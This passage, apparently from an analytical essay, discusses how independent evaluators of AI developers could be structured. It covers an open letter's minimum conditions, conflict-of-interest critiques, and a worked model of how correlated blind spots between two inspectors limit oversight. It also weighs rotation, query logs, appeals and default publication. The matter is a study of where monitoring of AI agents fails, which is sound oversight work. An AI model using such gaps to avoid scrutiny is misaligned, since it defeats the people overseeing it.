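On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, an association of evaluation organisations published an open letter. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who run or work for evaluators. They set five conditions:

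- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. No payment or reward should depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should admit more than one organisation, covering different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
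- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak directly to the board. Redactions should follow a time-limited process and protect only a short list of interests, such as privacy and security.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from hostile lawsuits and a source of money that will continue after an unwelcome report.
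- **Access.** They should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and talk to staff one to one.

The Accenture arrangement seems to break the condition about other business, unless a joint business group doesn't count as significant. The condition about ownership may need to be extended to cover takeover offers, which the letter doesn't mention. An assessor that might one day want to sell itself to the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused.

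The companies accept some of these conditions in principle. According to Reuters, OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, and that developers should protect sensitive information. It also wanted both sides to agree on the scope and access before testing starts. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors change the scope as they go, because an important problem may emerge only during the work. They have the better argument, since an inspector who finds an unexplained password should be able to investigate it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

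In a critical reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members depend on the same small network. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, has worked for OpenAI, for a charity in this network and for research groups that the charity funded.

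Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid for the inspectors. He applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He doesn't claim to have measured influence, and his map of the network is incomplete.

His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they changed any finding. METR's reviews have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which counts somewhat against the idea that METR's connections make it lenient. There is more direct evidence of pressure over access. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that fear of discouraging future invitations affected how they wrote about OpenAI. Still, the letter's minimum conditions would let one donor fund every evaluator. Even if that donor never interfered, the evaluators might all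 come to worry about the same dangers and neglect others.

### When the inspector is the only reader

An inspector can become the only party able to check something, even without hiding anything. If a company has billions of logs that its staff have never opened, the first inspector to read them will be the only person who knows what they contain. The company could read them too, but may see no reason to spend the money.

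Secrecy that protects a test can also make the inspector harder to check. In the double-blind trial with Google's model, Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions, so it could neither prepare for them nor object to an unfair one. Some companies now rank AI models using their own private questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that these companies may have business relationships with the developers they rank. Outsiders who can't read the questions can't easily tell whether those relationships affect the results.

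A good set of checks would have to deal with three kinds of inspector. One approves a company's monitor in March, discovers in September that it never covered one group of agents, and is tempted to report that the fault began over the summer. Another looks up a neighbour's conversations. A third, in good faith, misreads an innocent phrase as a confession, like the inspector who misunderstood "side door".

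### What a second inspector adds

A second inspector might notice Vera's mistake or correct Ines's reading. How much this helps depends on whether the two inspectors overlook the same things. If each misses a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

At a correlation of 0, the two inspectors miss faults independently, and at a correlation of 1, they miss exactly the same faults. The table uses a miss rate of 30% for each inspector.

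| Correlation | Both miss | Extra faults the second finds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 15.75 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 24.75% | 5.25 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

If two inspectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches half as many additional faults as an independent inspector would, but may cost just as much. A less skilled inspector can be the better second hire if their errors are independent of the first inspector's. If the first misses 30% of faults and the second misses half, the two together would miss only 15%, which is less than two skilled inspectors would miss if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

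Shared tools can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose both inspectors rely on the same search program, which misses about 18% of the faults, and each inspector independently overlooks 15% of the rest. Each then misses 30% of the faults, and both miss the same 19.5%, as in the middle row of the table. Adding more inspectors who use the same program could not bring the share that all of them miss below about 18%.

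Shared data has much the same effect. If the operator gives both inspectors the same extract from the log, neither can find a fault in the part left out. Shared funders affect what inspectors look for. If every grant is for research on sabotage by AI, two inspectors may both search carefully for sabotage and fail to notice that the system gives worse advice to people who write poor English. People who trained together, or moved between the same few organisations, may also find the same explanation obvious.

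An overseer could estimate the correlation between two inspectors' misses by planting 100 faults in a test log. If each inspector missed 30 and both missed the same 20, the correlation would be (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. The practical way to reduce it is to choose inspectors who work differently. One could read the custodian's full log by hand while the other used a model from a different developer. They could compare results only after each had written down a conclusion. One might come from a nonprofit and the other from a government institute, so that they didn't depend on the same funder.

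### The other checks

Rotation works well in Vera's case, because she has a reason to admit the mistake first if she knows that a successor will read the March logs, provided that the custodian still has them. But rotation also loses experience. If a newcomer needs three months to understand a company, changing inspectors every year loses a quarter of the working time, and changing every four years loses about a sixteenth. Replacing half the team at a time would keep some of that experience. However, the field has so few organisations that the new inspector may be a former colleague of the old one. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

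A log of the inspector's own queries is the best protection against Tom. A program can compare every conversation he opened with the random sample and the approved requests, and flag the rest. The log could also show that Vera never opened the records of the missing agents before she approved the monitor. It wouldn't catch Ines's mistake, since she opened the right record for a good reason and misunderstood it. Somebody has to check this log too, but the chain of checkers can be short, because the reviewer needs only session numbers, times and reasons, which are much less tempting to misuse than the conversations.

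An appeal body would help most in Ines's case. The engineer could explain the phrase, and the body could read the original record without Ines's permission. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors. They also want companies' objections kept in the record and any remaining disputes sent to arbitration. An urgent warning should still go out during an appeal.

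Appeals are biased, however, because a company will challenge a harsh finding but not a lenient one. Nobody at the company would appeal against Vera's approval in March. An inspector who noticed this might become more lenient to avoid appeals. To correct this, the body could accept appeals from employees, users and other inspectors, and re-examine a random sample of favourable reports. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could fill much of this role. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. They also think lead auditors might have to sign their findings, since signatures have improved financial audits.

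Publication by default means a report appears on a fixed date unless someone other than the inspector and the company agrees to a delay. The report would leave out personal data and unrepaired weaknesses. Publication wouldn't expose Tom, and readers without the log couldn't correct Ines. It could help with Vera if her report had to state what she planned to check, what she read and what she left out. An engineer who saw a published list of the agents she had examined might have noticed in March that one group was missing.
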